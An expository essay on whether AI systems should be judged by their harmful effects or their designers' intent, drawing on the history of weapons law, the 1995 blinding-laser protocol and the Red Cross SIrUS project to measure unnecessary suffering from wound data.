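# Judging AI systems by the harm they do rather than by what their designers intended

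## Intent, foreseeable effect and observed effect

Under an effects-based standard for artificial intelligence (AI), a regulator, court or customer judges a system by the harm its use causes, without having to prove that anyone intended it. The more familiar approach is to judge a system by what its makers were trying to build. The main precedent for an effects-based standard in AI is the law of weapons, where governments have argued over the two approaches since the 1860s. Every weapon exists to injure or destroy, and lawyers must decide which injuries are excessive.

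Evidence about a harmful technology can concern designer intent, foreseeable effects or observed effects. Designer intent is what the makers meant the system to do, as shown by its stated purpose, its specification or their internal records. A foreseeable effect is one that people can expect without data from the system's actual use, for instance from tests. An observed effect is one that data show has followed from the system's use. An effects-based standard can rest on foreseeable effects, observed effects or both.

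Designer intent is easy to confuse with two other kinds of purpose. One is the user's intent. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to draft a letter from a bank wants something the chatbot's makers do not. The other is the system's own goals, in the loose sense that training may have left it working towards a result nobody specified, such as the user's approval. With weapons, the user's intent hardly varies. The Red Cross surgeon Coupland (2023), in *Superfluous Injury*, first published in 1998, observed that any use of a weapon against people carries an intent to cause bodily harm. He attributed the resulting suffering to a mixture of design and use. Design-dependent effects come from how the makers built a thing, whoever uses it, while use-dependent effects come from who uses it, on whom and how.

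An example helps explain the remaining terms. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A father asks how much of a painkiller to give his four-year-old, the chatbot replies with the adult dose, and the child spends a night in hospital. The poisoning is the harm, meaning damage to someone's life, health, property, rights or other interests. What happened becomes an incident once somebody records it, because an incident is a recorded event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, here perhaps the number of conversations about children's doses. Without a figure for exposure, nobody can tell whether there was one poisoning in two hundred such conversations, which would be a scandal, or one in two million, which might not be.

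The baseline is the rate of harm used for comparison, such as the rate of dosing errors among parents who read the leaflet or ring the pharmacist. A threshold is the level of harm at which the standard requires a consequence, such as a report to the regulator or withdrawal of the chatbot. Attribution means showing that the system caused the harm and identifying which part of it or which party was responsible. For example, the father may have misread a correct answer, or the pharmacy may have loaded an outdated dosing table into a sound model.

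The pharmacy easily passes a test of designer intent, since nobody there wanted to poison a child. Whether it passes a test of foreseeable effect depends on whether a competent tester would have found the error before launch. Judging it by observed effect requires counting the poisonings.

### The weapons-law texts and their translation

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface. A version modified in 1867 would also explode in something as soft as a human body. The danger to troops led the Tsar to invite other states to a military commission in St Petersburg (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, *New wars, new weapons?*, 2002). The resulting declaration of 1868 banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

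Its lasting importance lies in the preamble, where the delegates gave their reasons. They held that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces. Disabling soldiers is enough for that, so an army goes beyond the object if it uses arms which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". The delegates therefore judged a weapon's effect on the body against the purpose of war, regardless of what the bullet's inventor intended.

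The preamble led to a general rule. In 1874, delegates at a conference in Brussels drafted a ban in French on weapons "propres à causer des maux superflus", roughly "apt to cause superfluous harms". The Hague Regulations on land warfare made the phrase part of binding law in Article 23(e). The French wording barely changed for a century, while the English translation varied.

| Text | French | English |
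|---|---|---|
| Brussels draft, 1874 | propres à causer des maux superflus | calculated to cause unnecessary suffering |
| Hague Regulations, 1899 | propres à causer des maux superflus | of a nature to cause superfluous injury |
| Hague Regulations, 1907 | propres à causer des maux superflus | calculated to cause unnecessary suffering |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 35(2), 1977 | de nature à causer des maux superflus | of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering |

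Only the French text of the Hague Regulations is authentic. Its phrase "propres à" describes a tendency of the weapon, which a surgeon or a ballistics laboratory can investigate. The English translation, "calculated to", could once mean much the same, "likely to", but it ordinarily means "planned to". A reader who takes it in that sense has to ask what the designer, or the ministry that adopted the weapon, intended. A ban on weapons with certain effects then becomes a ban on weapons whose makers wanted those effects, and a government can answer a complaint about wounds by explaining its motives.

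Meyrowitz (2021), in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, an article from 1994, found that the English translation also narrowed the kinds of harm that count. The French "maux" covers deaths and material damage as well as pain, but "suffering" does not. He rejected interpreting the rule by presuming that those who break it have evil intentions, such as sadism or cruelty.

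In January 1974 Leonard Niederlehner, acting general counsel of the US Department of Defense, relied on the mistranslation when he answered a congressman who had asked whether the M-16 rifle was lawful. He argued that the words "calculated to cause" put an "element of intent" into the rule. The law professor Paust (1974), in *Weapons Regulation, Military Necessity and Legal Standards*, replied that the authoritative French text contains no such word and that a weapon's illegality must depend substantially on its effects. Paust held that state of mind matters when a court tries a person for designing, adopting or using an illegal weapon, but that even then the court should ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

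Paust wanted more tests of the M-16 but did not claim that it was unlawful. A specification is not always enough to foresee an effect. The Soviet AK-47's bullet, for example, carried about 23 per cent more energy than the M-16's, which suggested worse wounds, but it might pass no more of that energy to the body.

Governments restored "of a nature to cause" in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Carnahan (1996) points out in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* that the Security Council still accepted the older wording, "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", in the 1993 statute of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Article 35(3) of the protocol combines both tests. It forbids methods of warfare that are "intended, or may be expected" to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment,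 so either intent or a foreseeable result is enough. Some AI statutes use a similar two-part wording.

### Judging a weapon before its use

A rule about effects is of little use unless someone is responsible for predicting them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. This is a test of foreseeable effect, and reviewers work from trials, computer models and medical assessments. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that they judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews.

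In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, part of the Red Cross study of customary law, records that the court placed the ban on such suffering among the "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law. To apply the definition, a reviewer must estimate the harm that the weapon does and the least harm that would achieve the same end, but doesn't need evidence about the designer's state of mind. The court gave no unit for measuring harm, a gap that the Red Cross's SIrUS Project was then trying to fill with medical data.

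Lawyers disagree about who should weigh the suffering a weapon is expected to cause against its military advantage. Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer who had reviewed weapons himself, gave this task to the reviewer. Meyrowitz held that once states have adopted a specific ban, it applies even where the weapon would obviously cause no superfluous injury, and no commander may redo the weighing. The two views are compatible if states do the weighing when they write a ban, though each reviewing state is then left to judge weapons that have no specific ban.

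Article 36 gives observed effects a much smaller role. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, by the British army lawyer McClelland (2003), describes how armies monitor equipment in service, but the treaty obliges states to review only what is new. Buchan counts a materially changed weapon as new, but he denies that AI-enabled weapons need continuous review. Australia's defence department, by contrast, reviews autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. The Australian position looks safer for any system that keeps learning after deployment, because its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to modify it.

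### Blinding lasers

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a treaty that governments adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995, is the hardest case for the distinction between purpose and effect. Doswald-Beck followed the negotiations as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how the text shifted from effects towards purpose under pressure from armies that already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets.

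In August 1994 Sweden first proposed a ban on using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". The ICRC wanted no mention of intention or foreseeability and proposed a flat prohibition on blinding as a method of warfare. By January 1995 the chairman's draft used the familiar wording "of a nature to cause permanent blindness". Britain and France objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might be accused of doing it deliberately. British delegates added that their army would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate.

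The final text follows a policy that the US Department of Defense had announced three weeks before the conference. Article 1 bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans took it to include weapons for which blinding was only one function, the French understood it as "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, they wrote the American reading into the article, which covers lasers that have blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers. Under Article 3, the ban does not cover blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use.

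Two products that were close to sale in 1995 show how much can depend on a stated purpose. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser in a leaflet that listed injuring the eyes of enemy combatants as a major application. The fact sheet for the Laser Countermeasure System, an American device mounted on an M16 rifle, described its purpose as detecting and jamming the enemy's optical equipment. The device could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away, and its reviewers had not ruled out that use. Article 1 prohibits the Chinese laser because of its leaflet, but there is at least an argument that it permits the American one. Doswald-Beck also considers a laser aimed at binoculars, which leaves the glass undamaged but blinds the person looking through it. She denies that anyone could call such an injury incidental.

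A test based on effects would count all blinding by lasers, including by range-finders. This appeals to anyone concerned with the victims, but the test could also rule out lasers that spare civilians by guiding weapons accurately. A test of observed effects could not have produced the 1995 ban, because no army had yet used blinding laser weapons on the battlefield. Governments adopted the ban largely because of foreseeable effects, though they set its limits by the weapons' purpose. Four ICRC expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 had examined what lasers do to the retina and how sudden blindness affects a person's life, and news then came that manufacture was imminent.

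Delegates still had trouble deciding how much lost sight amounts to blindness. They chose a visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what others see at 200. A specialist had told them that this scale measures blur and fits cataracts better than holes in the retina, but they kept it because no other measure was internationally recognized.

Purpose is also harder to separate from foreseeable effect than it appears in the treaty. Any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one, so the designer of a "dazzler" knows that it will sometimes blind. Carnahan, who thought blinding lasers lawful before the protocol, worried about an old legal maxim that people intend the natural and reasonable consequences of their acts. Under that maxim, any use of a portable laser that might foreseeably blind an enemy would count as deliberate blinding. Armies escaped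 this result only because Article 3 expressly exempts incidental effects. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser during the conference, which suggests that its officials did not want to rely on the exemption.

### The argument for judging AI by its effects

The argument for bringing an effects test to AI has four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

A general-purpose system is hard to judge by its intended purpose because it has no single one. The same language model drafts wedding speeches, writes software and answers questions about medicines, and a maker who says its purpose is "being useful" gives no way to tell good results from bad. International lawyers had a similar problem with the "object of war", and Meyrowitz explains that they gave it up as a standard because its meaning could be stretched indefinitely. But general-purpose systems are also harder to judge by their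 effects, which depend partly on who uses them. If a model does harm mainly when fraudsters use it, the number of frauds depends on the fraudsters as much as on the model, and its maker can fairly object to answering for what they do. That objection is strong against raw totals but weaker against comparisons that hold the use constant, because if two models respond differently to the same fraudulent request, the difference comes from how their makers built them.

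Much of an AI system's behaviour is also learned rather than specified. Buchan notes that developers of neural networks cannot always explain why their systems act as they do, and that a system that keeps learning can acquire behaviour it lacked in testing. Even a sincere specification is therefore poor evidence of what the system will do. But the same ignorance makes effects harder to predict. Experts could foresee what a laser would do to an eye because they understood the injury, whereas a reviewer who cannot explain a system can say much less about how it will behave in conditions that the tests left out. This favours judging systems by their observed effects, which become available only after someone has come to harm.

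Testing can partly make up for not knowing why a system behaves as it does. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that reliably tells soldiers from civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does far worse otherwise. A reviewer can measure that difference without knowing its cause, and restrict the vehicle's use accordingly. But Buchan warns that a good record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

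The third premise is that intent is hard to prove. Some delegations in Vienna made this complaint about a German draft based on orders to use lasers "for the purpose of blinding", and the problem is worse in a large company, where hundreds of people shape a product. The chairman and the ICRC's delegation replied persuasively that criminal courts and the law of war already require proof of intent for many offences. Sometimes a sales leaflet is enough to prove it. Causation can be just as hard to prove. An investigator needs a record of the conversation to show that the pharmacy's chatbot, and not the father's misreading, put the child in hospital, and the company may have the only copy. As a general claim, the third premise is the weakest of the four. It is most persuasive where a harm grew out of training and no one chose it, because then there is no intent to find.

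Finally, the victim suffers the same loss whatever the maker wanted. Germany's delegates made a similar point in Vienna when they reminded the others to worry about the potential victims of blinding, not the potential war criminals. The best reply is that knowing the maker's intent helps us predict future harm. A maker who wants a harm will work around obstacles to it, while one who causes it by accident has reason to repair the fault, so two systems with equal records of harm may deserve different treatment.

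Paust's approach answers much of this objection. He would judge a weapon's legality mainly by its effects, and a person's guilt by what that person intended or should have foreseen. A regulator who followed him could withdraw the pharmacy's chatbot because of the poisonings alone, and would need to know what the staff had intended or could have foreseen only to punish them.

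## The Red Cross attempt to measure unnecessary suffering

Between 1996 and 2001 the ICRC tried to develop a unit of measurement for the ban on unnecessary suffering, which had none. The effort grew out of a dispute over anti-personnel mines. Delegates at the Vienna conference of October 1995, which produced the blinding-laser protocol, failed to agree on how to limit mines. Supporters of a ban could not prove that mines cause superfluous injury, which would have shown that mines were already illegal. Shortly before the conference resumed in April 1996, *The Effect of Weapons* (Coupland, 1996) proposed using hospital records to settle such questions. Coupland had worked as a surgeon in all the hospitals that supplied the records.

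In March 1996, the month the article appeared, the ICRC held a symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, on the medical profession and the effects of weapons. Participants concluded that doctors have a responsibility to help governments use health data to decide which weapons cause superfluous injury. A group of experts in weapons, medicine, law and communications then took up the work, which they named the SIrUS Project after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The ICRC published their proposal in September 1997. Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause “Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering”* presented an abridged version to doctors in January 1998.

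### Conventional weapons as the baseline

The project relies on doctors' ability to measure what weapons do to people, both in a single wound and across everyone a type of weapon has injured. Armies have used rifles, shells and grenades for generations, and there are plentiful records of the injuries, which can serve as a baseline for all weapons. The experts looked for effects that conventional weapons do not cause, or cause less often, and turned these differences into criteria. Governments would then apply the criteria in the reviews of new weapons that they are already obliged to carry out.

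Coupland called this a reversal of current thinking, because lawyers usually began with a weapon's technology. His example was the dum-dum bullet, which has an exposed lead tip and spreads open in the body. Governments banned it in 1899 because it made large wounds, but their ban described the bullet rather than the wound. A manufacturer can therefore make a lawful bullet faster so that it produces a wound just as large. A rule based on the size of the wound would cover both bullets.

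Choosing the baseline takes a moral judgement as well as a measurement. In 1996 Coupland supposed that most people would agree that conventional weapons cause "enough suffering, if not already too much". The ICRC's film *The SIrUS project* (1998) offered the effects of these weapons as a standard for what is *not* superfluous injury. But hospital data show how much harm armies usually inflict, not how much of it is necessary. A method that takes the rifle as its standard is not designed to find that rifles cause superfluous injury. Coupland accepted this, writing that the project did not classify any weapon as acceptable or unacceptable, and that it would fail if people rejected it for falling short of total disarmament.

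"Conventional weapon" has no formal definition. The experts used the term for weapons now in service that injure by missiles or non-nuclear explosions and do not foreseeably strike a particular part of the body. Buried mines explode and were in wide use, but the experts left them out of the baseline because they strike the foot or leg. This made the baseline much stricter. Giannou and Baldan (2009), in *War Surgery*, the ICRC's manual for field surgeons, report that 21 per cent of 16,172 patients in a later version of the database had wounds of the most severe grade. That figure, which includes mine injuries, is about twice the share the SIrUS group found for bullets.

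### The wound database

The ICRC had begun keeping the records in January 1991 to follow the workload of its hospitals. Staff filled in a form for every war-wounded patient who died or left surgical care in Peshawar and Quetta in Pakistan, Kabul in Afghanistan, Khao-I-Dang in Thailand and Lokichokio in Kenya. The form recorded the cause of the injury, the time between injury and admission, the wound's classification, the number of operations, the units of blood, the days in hospital, and whether the patient died or lost a lower limb. The database held 23,767 patients when Coupland wrote his first article. He analysed 17,068 of them, leaving out incomplete records, readmissions and injuries such as blunt trauma. By 1997 the database held 26,636.

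Staff did not ask whether a patient was a soldier or a civilian, so that nobody could accuse the ICRC of collecting military intelligence. At least 35 per cent of the patients in the first analysis were probably civilians, since they were female, under 16, or 50 and over. Coupland believed fewer than one in ten of the casualties in these wars reached an ICRC hospital. The records covered only people who had survived the journey, so he used armies' medical publications for deaths in the field.

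Records kept to track workload have weaknesses as legal evidence. Giannou and Baldan mention clerical errors, missing files, confusion over categories and constant staff turnover. Hospital staff had only the patient's word for the cause of an injury, and many patients knew only that a "bomb" or a "gun" had hurt them. The form did not distinguish anti-personnel mines from anti-tank mines. Coupland used mine patients who had lost a limb as a stand-in for people who had stepped on a buried mine.

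### Grading a wound

Coupland had also devised the Red Cross wound classification, which surgeons use to score a wound when they first examine it. Scoring takes seconds and needs no special equipment. The surgeon measures the entry and exit wounds in centimetres and checks, before surgery, whether the cavity between them admits two fingers. The rest of the score records any fracture, any injury to a vital structure such as a major artery, and any metal visible on an X-ray. The wound's size, the cavity and any fracture determine its grade. The definitions below come from Giannou and Baldan's manual, which uses a version of the score that ICRC surgeons revised in 2002.

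| Grade | Entry plus exit wound | Cavity and fracture | Energy transferred to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 cm | No two-finger cavity, and at most a simple fracture | Low |
| 2 | Under 10 cm | A two-finger cavity or a badly shattered bone | High |
| 3 | 10 cm or more | A two-finger cavity or a badly shattered bone | Massive |

Suppose a bullet enters through a 1 cm hole, shatters a bone and leaves through a 6 cm hole. The two holes add up to 7 cm, so the wound is grade 2. When a mine tears off a leg, the surgeon scores the open end of the limb as a combined entry and exit wound with a cavity and a shattered bone, which makes it grade 3.

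The grade is a good guide to how much treatment a patient will need. *Using the Red Cross wound classification to predict treatment needs in children* (2020) covers 2,463 children under 15 treated for limb wounds in ICRC hospitals. The median stay was 15 days for grade 1 and 40 days for grade 3, and children with grade 3 wounds needed about twice as much blood. Death rates did not differ significantly between the grades. The researchers also recommended measuring how far surgeons agree when they score the same wound, which would matter a great deal if a weapon's legality depended on the grade.

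A wound's grade is a poor guide to whether the patient will die, because a tiny fragment can kill if it hits the heart or brain, while many people with very large wounds to the head or trunk die before they reach a hospital. In Kabul between 1990 and 1992, according to Giannou and Baldan, 9 of 120 patients with grade 1 abdominal wounds died, but none of the 5 with grade 3 wounds did. Anyone assessing a weapon therefore needs mortality figures as well as wound grades.

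### From nine proposals to four criteria

In 1996 Coupland proposed nine tests, and a weapon that failed any of them would count as causing superfluous injury. Six had numerical limits, including a field mortality of 25 per cent and a 10 per cent share of grade 3 wounds among those who reach hospital. The table shows the other four limits beside his data.

| Measure | Limit in 1996 | Fragments | Bullets | Mine amputations |
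|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Average stay in hospital | One month | 13.7 days | 18.1 days | 32.3 days |
| Average number of operations | 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Survivors who needed blood | 20% | 14.2% | 16.4% | 74.9% |

The remaining tests were not numerical. They ruled out weapons that inevitably cause permanent disability, target a specific part of the body's anatomy, physiology or biochemistry, or cause injuries that a non-specialist hospital cannot treat.

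Three of the four limits in the table fall between the figures for bullets and those for mine amputations. This may be because buried mines really are a different kind of weapon, or because whoever chose the limits already wanted mines banned, as the ICRC did. The gap in blood transfusions, which fits the first explanation, is certainly large. The exception in 1996 was hospital mortality, which for mine amputations was below the 7 per cent limit. In 1997 the group lowered that limit to 5 per cent, and mine amputations, by then at 6.2 per cent, exceeded it. Coupland described the new threshold as "on the conservative side of the established baseline" but gave no calculation for it.

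The group also reduced the nine tests to four. Meeting any one of the resulting SIrUS criteria was enough to mark a weapon out.

| Criterion | Effect of the weapon | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A specific disease; a specific abnormal physiological or psychological state; a specific and permanent disability; or a specific disfigurement | Conventional weapons do not foreseeably single out one part or function of the body |
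| 2 | Field mortality above 25%, or hospital mortality above 5% | Field mortality of 18% to 22% in army records; hospital mortality of 4.0% for fragments and 4.6% for bullets |
| 3 | Grade 3 wounds on the Red Cross classification | Grade 3 wounds in 8.3% of 3,157 fragment injuries and 9.9% of 5,138 bullet injuries |
| 4 | Effects with no well-recognized and proven treatment | Surgeons have established ways to treat most conventional wounds |

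The Red Cross dropped hospital stays from the tests but kept transfusions and operations as reasons for applying criterion 1. For example, a weapon that foreseeably caused bleeding in the gut would make transfusion unavoidable, and hospitals in a war zone often cannot test blood for HIV or hepatitis. A weapon that disfigured faces would leave victims needing repeated reconstructive surgery in specialist centres.

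### How well the data support the criteria

Criterion 2 is the most precise of the four and the easiest to check. The hospital figures cover patients who arrived within 24 hours of injury. The four main rows below total 8,762 patients, though the title of the original table misprints this as 8,672. I calculated the intervals in the last column.

| Cause of injury | Patients | Deaths | Mortality | 95% interval |
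|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 2,926 | 118 | 4.0% | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Bullets | 2,706 | 124 | 4.6% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Burns | 102 | 19 | 18.6% | 11.1% to 26.2% |
| Mines, all injuries | 3,028 | 121 | 4.0% | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Mine amputations (part of the row above) | 890 | 55 | 6.2% | 4.6% to 7.8% |

The row for bullets shows how the calculation works. Dividing 124 deaths by 2,706 patients gives a proportion, *p*, of 0.0458. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move that proportion, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, and comes to 0.0040. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*, from about 3.8 to 5.4 per cent.

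The threshold of 5 per cent lies inside that interval. The true mortality could therefore be above the threshold, so the data do not establish that the bullet, the baseline weapon, passes the test. The ICRC would have needed about 9,600 bullet patients to bring the top of the interval down to 5 per cent at the same mortality. Coupland's 1996 count was even closer to the threshold, with 121 deaths among 2,432 bullet patients. One more death would have taken the rate past 5 per cent. The interval for mine amputations also includes the threshold, so the hospital data do not establish that buried mines fail. Only burns clearly exceed the threshold. Coupland's own statistical test found no significant difference between fragments, bullets and mines as a whole.

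Hospital mortality also depends on transport, a more basic difficulty that a larger sample would not remove. Giannou and Baldan report that among ICRC patients admitted between January 1991 and July 1993, 5.5 per cent of those who arrived within six hours died, compared with 2.3 per cent of those who took more than three days. On long journeys, the most severely wounded die before reaching hospital. Restricting the analysis to the first 24 hours reduced this effect but did not remove it, since mortality among those who arrived after six to 24 hours was 3.9 per cent, still lower than among those who arrived sooner. A faster ambulance service could therefore push a weapon over the threshold even if the weapon had not changed. The manual calls mortality rates in ICRC hospitals "not a credible statistic".

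The field half of criterion 2 has a similar problem. The army figures of 18 to 22 per cent are averages across all the weapons in a campaign, and rifles are deadlier than average. Giannou and Baldan put the lethality of military rifle bullets at 30 to 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for shell fragments and 10 per cent for grenade fragments. These figures include deaths in hospital, which their manual puts at about 5 per cent of casualties. Subtracting those deaths leaves a field mortality for rifles of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, which is at or above the threshold. Coupland himself wrote in 1996 that a rifle kills about a quarter of its casualties.

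Criterion 3 specifies a grade of wound but not how often a weapon must inflict it. Read literally, it applies to any weapon that ever inflicts a grade 3 wound, including the rifle. The 10 per cent limit of 1996 appears only in Coupland's explanation of the criterion, where he says that conventional weapons stay below it. Even if the group had kept that limit, it would be unclear whether bullets met it, because the published 95 per cent interval for the share of bullet wounds that are grade 3 runs from 9.1 to 10.7 per cent. One practical advantage of criterion 3 is that a laboratory could apply it before anyone was shot, using a test the Swiss government had proposed for whether ammunition is likely to produce large wounds.

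The wound database offers little support for criterion 1. The ICRC's form had no entry for psychological state or disfigurement, so the records could not show how often conventional weapons cause either. The criterion depends instead on Coupland's definitions of "specific" and "abnormal", which are reasonable but not based on measurements. He conceded that all weapons cause fear and stress but held that these reactions are neither specific nor abnormal. He treated the hormonal response to a bullet wound as an ordinary effect of the wound, but considered the same response specific and abnormal if a chemical or a beam caused it without physical injury.

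Coupland also gave a moral reason for criterion 1, and it is more persuasive. People seem to find it abhorrent to study how the body works in order to design a weapon that interferes with it. He thought this revulsion helped explain why governments had banned chemical, biological and blinding weapons in particular.

Criterion 4 rests on clinical knowledge, and its clearest case is laser injury to the retina, which even the best eye hospitals could not repair. For other injuries, the outcome of treatment depends heavily on the hospital. Many burn patients died in ICRC wards partly because the specialist care that might have saved them was too expensive to provide in a war zone. Coupland answered that a weapon's victims have to rely on the hospitals that exist, and that the ICRC's were often better than the local ones.

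### Applying the criteria

The project applied its criteria to weapons that governments had already banned and to others that were still in dispute.

| Weapon | Criteria that apply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | 2 and 3 | They usually kill, or leave very large limb wounds |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1, possibly 2 and 4 | They cause specific diseases or abnormal bodily states |
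| Blinding lasers | 1 and 4 | They cause a specific, permanent disability with no treatment |
| Buried anti-personnel mines | 1, 2 and 3 | They destroy the foot or leg |
| Anti-tank weapons | 2, but exempt | They often kill the crew, but armies need them |

Every banned weapon the project considered meets at least one criterion. Coupland presented this as support for the criteria, but the experts who wrote them already knew which weapons governments had banned. Applying the criteria to a weapon that nobody had yet judged would have been a stronger test. The hospital tables have no rows for exploding bullets, chemical weapons or lasers, so the experts judged those weapons by inferring their effects from how they work.

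For blinding lasers the inference is sound, because the injury is well understood. Unlike the 1995 protocol, it does not depend on the designer's purpose. Coupland answered the argument that it is kinder to blind a soldier than to kill him by pointing out that conventional weapons leave most of their casualties alive, so a blinded soldier would not necessarily have died otherwise. He added that the argument ignores the psychological shock of sudden blindness and the burden on a society whose soldiers come home blind.

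The case against buried mines is strong under criteria 1 and 3, because the amputation of a foot or leg is both a specific disability and a grade 3 wound. The case under criterion 2 depends on deaths outside hospital. Surveys in poor countries with many mines, such as Cambodia and Angola, found that well over half of the people who lost limbs to anti-personnel mines died. But Giannou and Baldan warn that it is hard to separate the effect of the mine from the lack of transport and surgery.

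Anti-tank weapons were the hardest case for the project's logic. A weapon that can destroy a tank will often kill the people inside it, so criterion 2 appears to apply. Coupland said that criterion 2 could not be used to show that these weapons cause superfluous injury "because of the military need to use such weapons". Criterion 1 would still protect the crew against, for example, a weapon that gave them epileptic convulsions. The exemption is sensible, since hardly any government would give up its means of stopping tanks, but it rests on military need, which is not in any of the four criteria. Military need might also justify exempting other weapons, and the project had no rule for deciding which.

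### Design and use

The criteria cover only foreseeable, design-dependent effects. Coupland's example is a modern rifle, whose bullet can deposit up to 2,500 joules of energy in the body. That capacity to wound is design-dependent. Someone may fire the rifle blindly into a crowd, or a sniper may aim it at people's heads, so who is hit, how many of them die and what share have limb wounds are use-dependent effects. The part of the body injured can be either kind of effect. It is use-dependent when a sniper aims at the head, but design-dependent with a buried mine, which injures the foot or leg no matter who laid it or who steps on it.

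With this distinction, the experts could set aside much of the law of war. When a weapon hits soldiers and civilians alike, the cause is usually how people use it, and other rules deal with that. Some weapons are indiscriminate by design (Coupland's example was anti-personnel mines), but the project left this problem to those other rules too.

The distinction is clearest when a weapon does nearly the same thing every time, as a mine or a blinding laser does. It works less well for rates. A rifle's mortality rate depends on its design, but also on the range, the part of the body hit and the distance to a surgeon. The project therefore used a large amount of data from many battles, which reflected the ordinary mixture of design, use and chance. This is a fair way to describe weapons with a long record, but it cannot supply a rate for a new weapon, for which only a predictable injury or a laboratory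 test would help.

### Endorsement and revision

The project then sought support from professional bodies. In October 1998 the World Medical Association called on its member associations to endorse the criteria, and by April 1999 thirteen national medical associations and sixteen other medical institutions had done so. In endorsing the criteria, they recognized the study as valid and recommended that governments use its findings to decide which weapons cause superfluous injury. This did not mean that doctors approved of the weapons that passed, since the association held that "no weapon is medically acceptable to physicians". Medical bodies were well placed to judge the wound data but had no special authority on a weapon's military advantage.

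In May 1999 the ICRC discussed the project with government lawyers and with military and civilian doctors. It then revised its proposal for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which met in Geneva that October and November. It replaced the four criteria with a list of effects that had not been common in the wars of the previous fifty years. The list kept most of the old content, including specific disabilities, grade 3 wounds and injuries without a proven treatment. But it referred to "inevitable or virtually inevitable death in the field" and a high hospital mortality rate instead of the thresholds of 25 and 5 per cent.

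The ICRC now asked a state reviewing a weapon to first establish whether the weapon's design would cause any of these effects. If so, the state should weigh them against the weapon's military utility and determine whether other lawful means without such effects could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The last step resembles the International Court of Justice's 1996 test. The ICRC also asked states to develop a common understanding of the norms for weapons reviews and to be more open about the results.

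The 1997 text classed any weapon that met a criterion as causing superfluous injury, while the 1999 text only called for a closer look at it. Anti-tank weapons therefore no longer needed an exemption, because a reviewer could weigh their usefulness against the deaths of the crew. The rifle's borderline figures also became less of a problem, since exceeding the baseline no longer proved that an injury was superfluous. But the ICRC gave no scale for weighing an injury against a military advantage, so two governments with the same medical data could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

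## Why governments did not accept the medical criteria

Government experts criticized the SIrUS criteria at the ICRC's meeting in May 1999. A revised proposal did not persuade them, and it was received coolly at the International Conference that autumn. McClelland records that the conference's plan of action for 2000 to 2003 encouraged states to set up weapons reviews and to engage with the SIrUS Project in doing so. The plan did not commit any government to using the ICRC's list of effects.

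In January 2000 the ICRC set out its proposals in a new document, and a year later government experts discussed them at Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists twenty states that took part, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel. None of the countries where the ICRC had collected its wound data is on the list. Daoust could name only five countries with a national weapons review procedure, and all five attended. The ICRC was therefore asking many of the others to add medical evidence to a procedure that, as far as it knew, they did not have.

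### Two accounts of the end

Daoust and colleagues, including Coupland, gave the Red Cross's brief account of the meeting in a 2002 footnote. They wrote that the project's specific proposals were "not broadly accepted" and that all the experts had acknowledged the importance of carrying out Article 36.

The American account is much harsher. W. Hays Parks reviewed weapons for the US Army and represented his government in the negotiations. In a talk to an arms industry symposium, *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms* (Parks, 2001), he claimed that experts at the 1999 and 2001 meetings had "roundly condemned SIrUS", and that the ICRC then "reallocated its priorities" and allowed the project to die.

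Coupland and Parks agree that governments rejected the proposals, but they differ on how much else governments rejected. McClelland, who reviewed equipment for the British army, is a useful third source because he had less at stake. He reports medical and legal criticism of the criteria, but also a general view that the project had usefully drawn attention to weapons reviews and the scientific evidence they need. Parks's description therefore seems fair for the criteria but too sweeping for the project as a whole. In *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (2010), Parks later called the process a "peer review". That term is generous, since many of the reviewers represented governments whose own weapons were at issue.

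### Objections to the data

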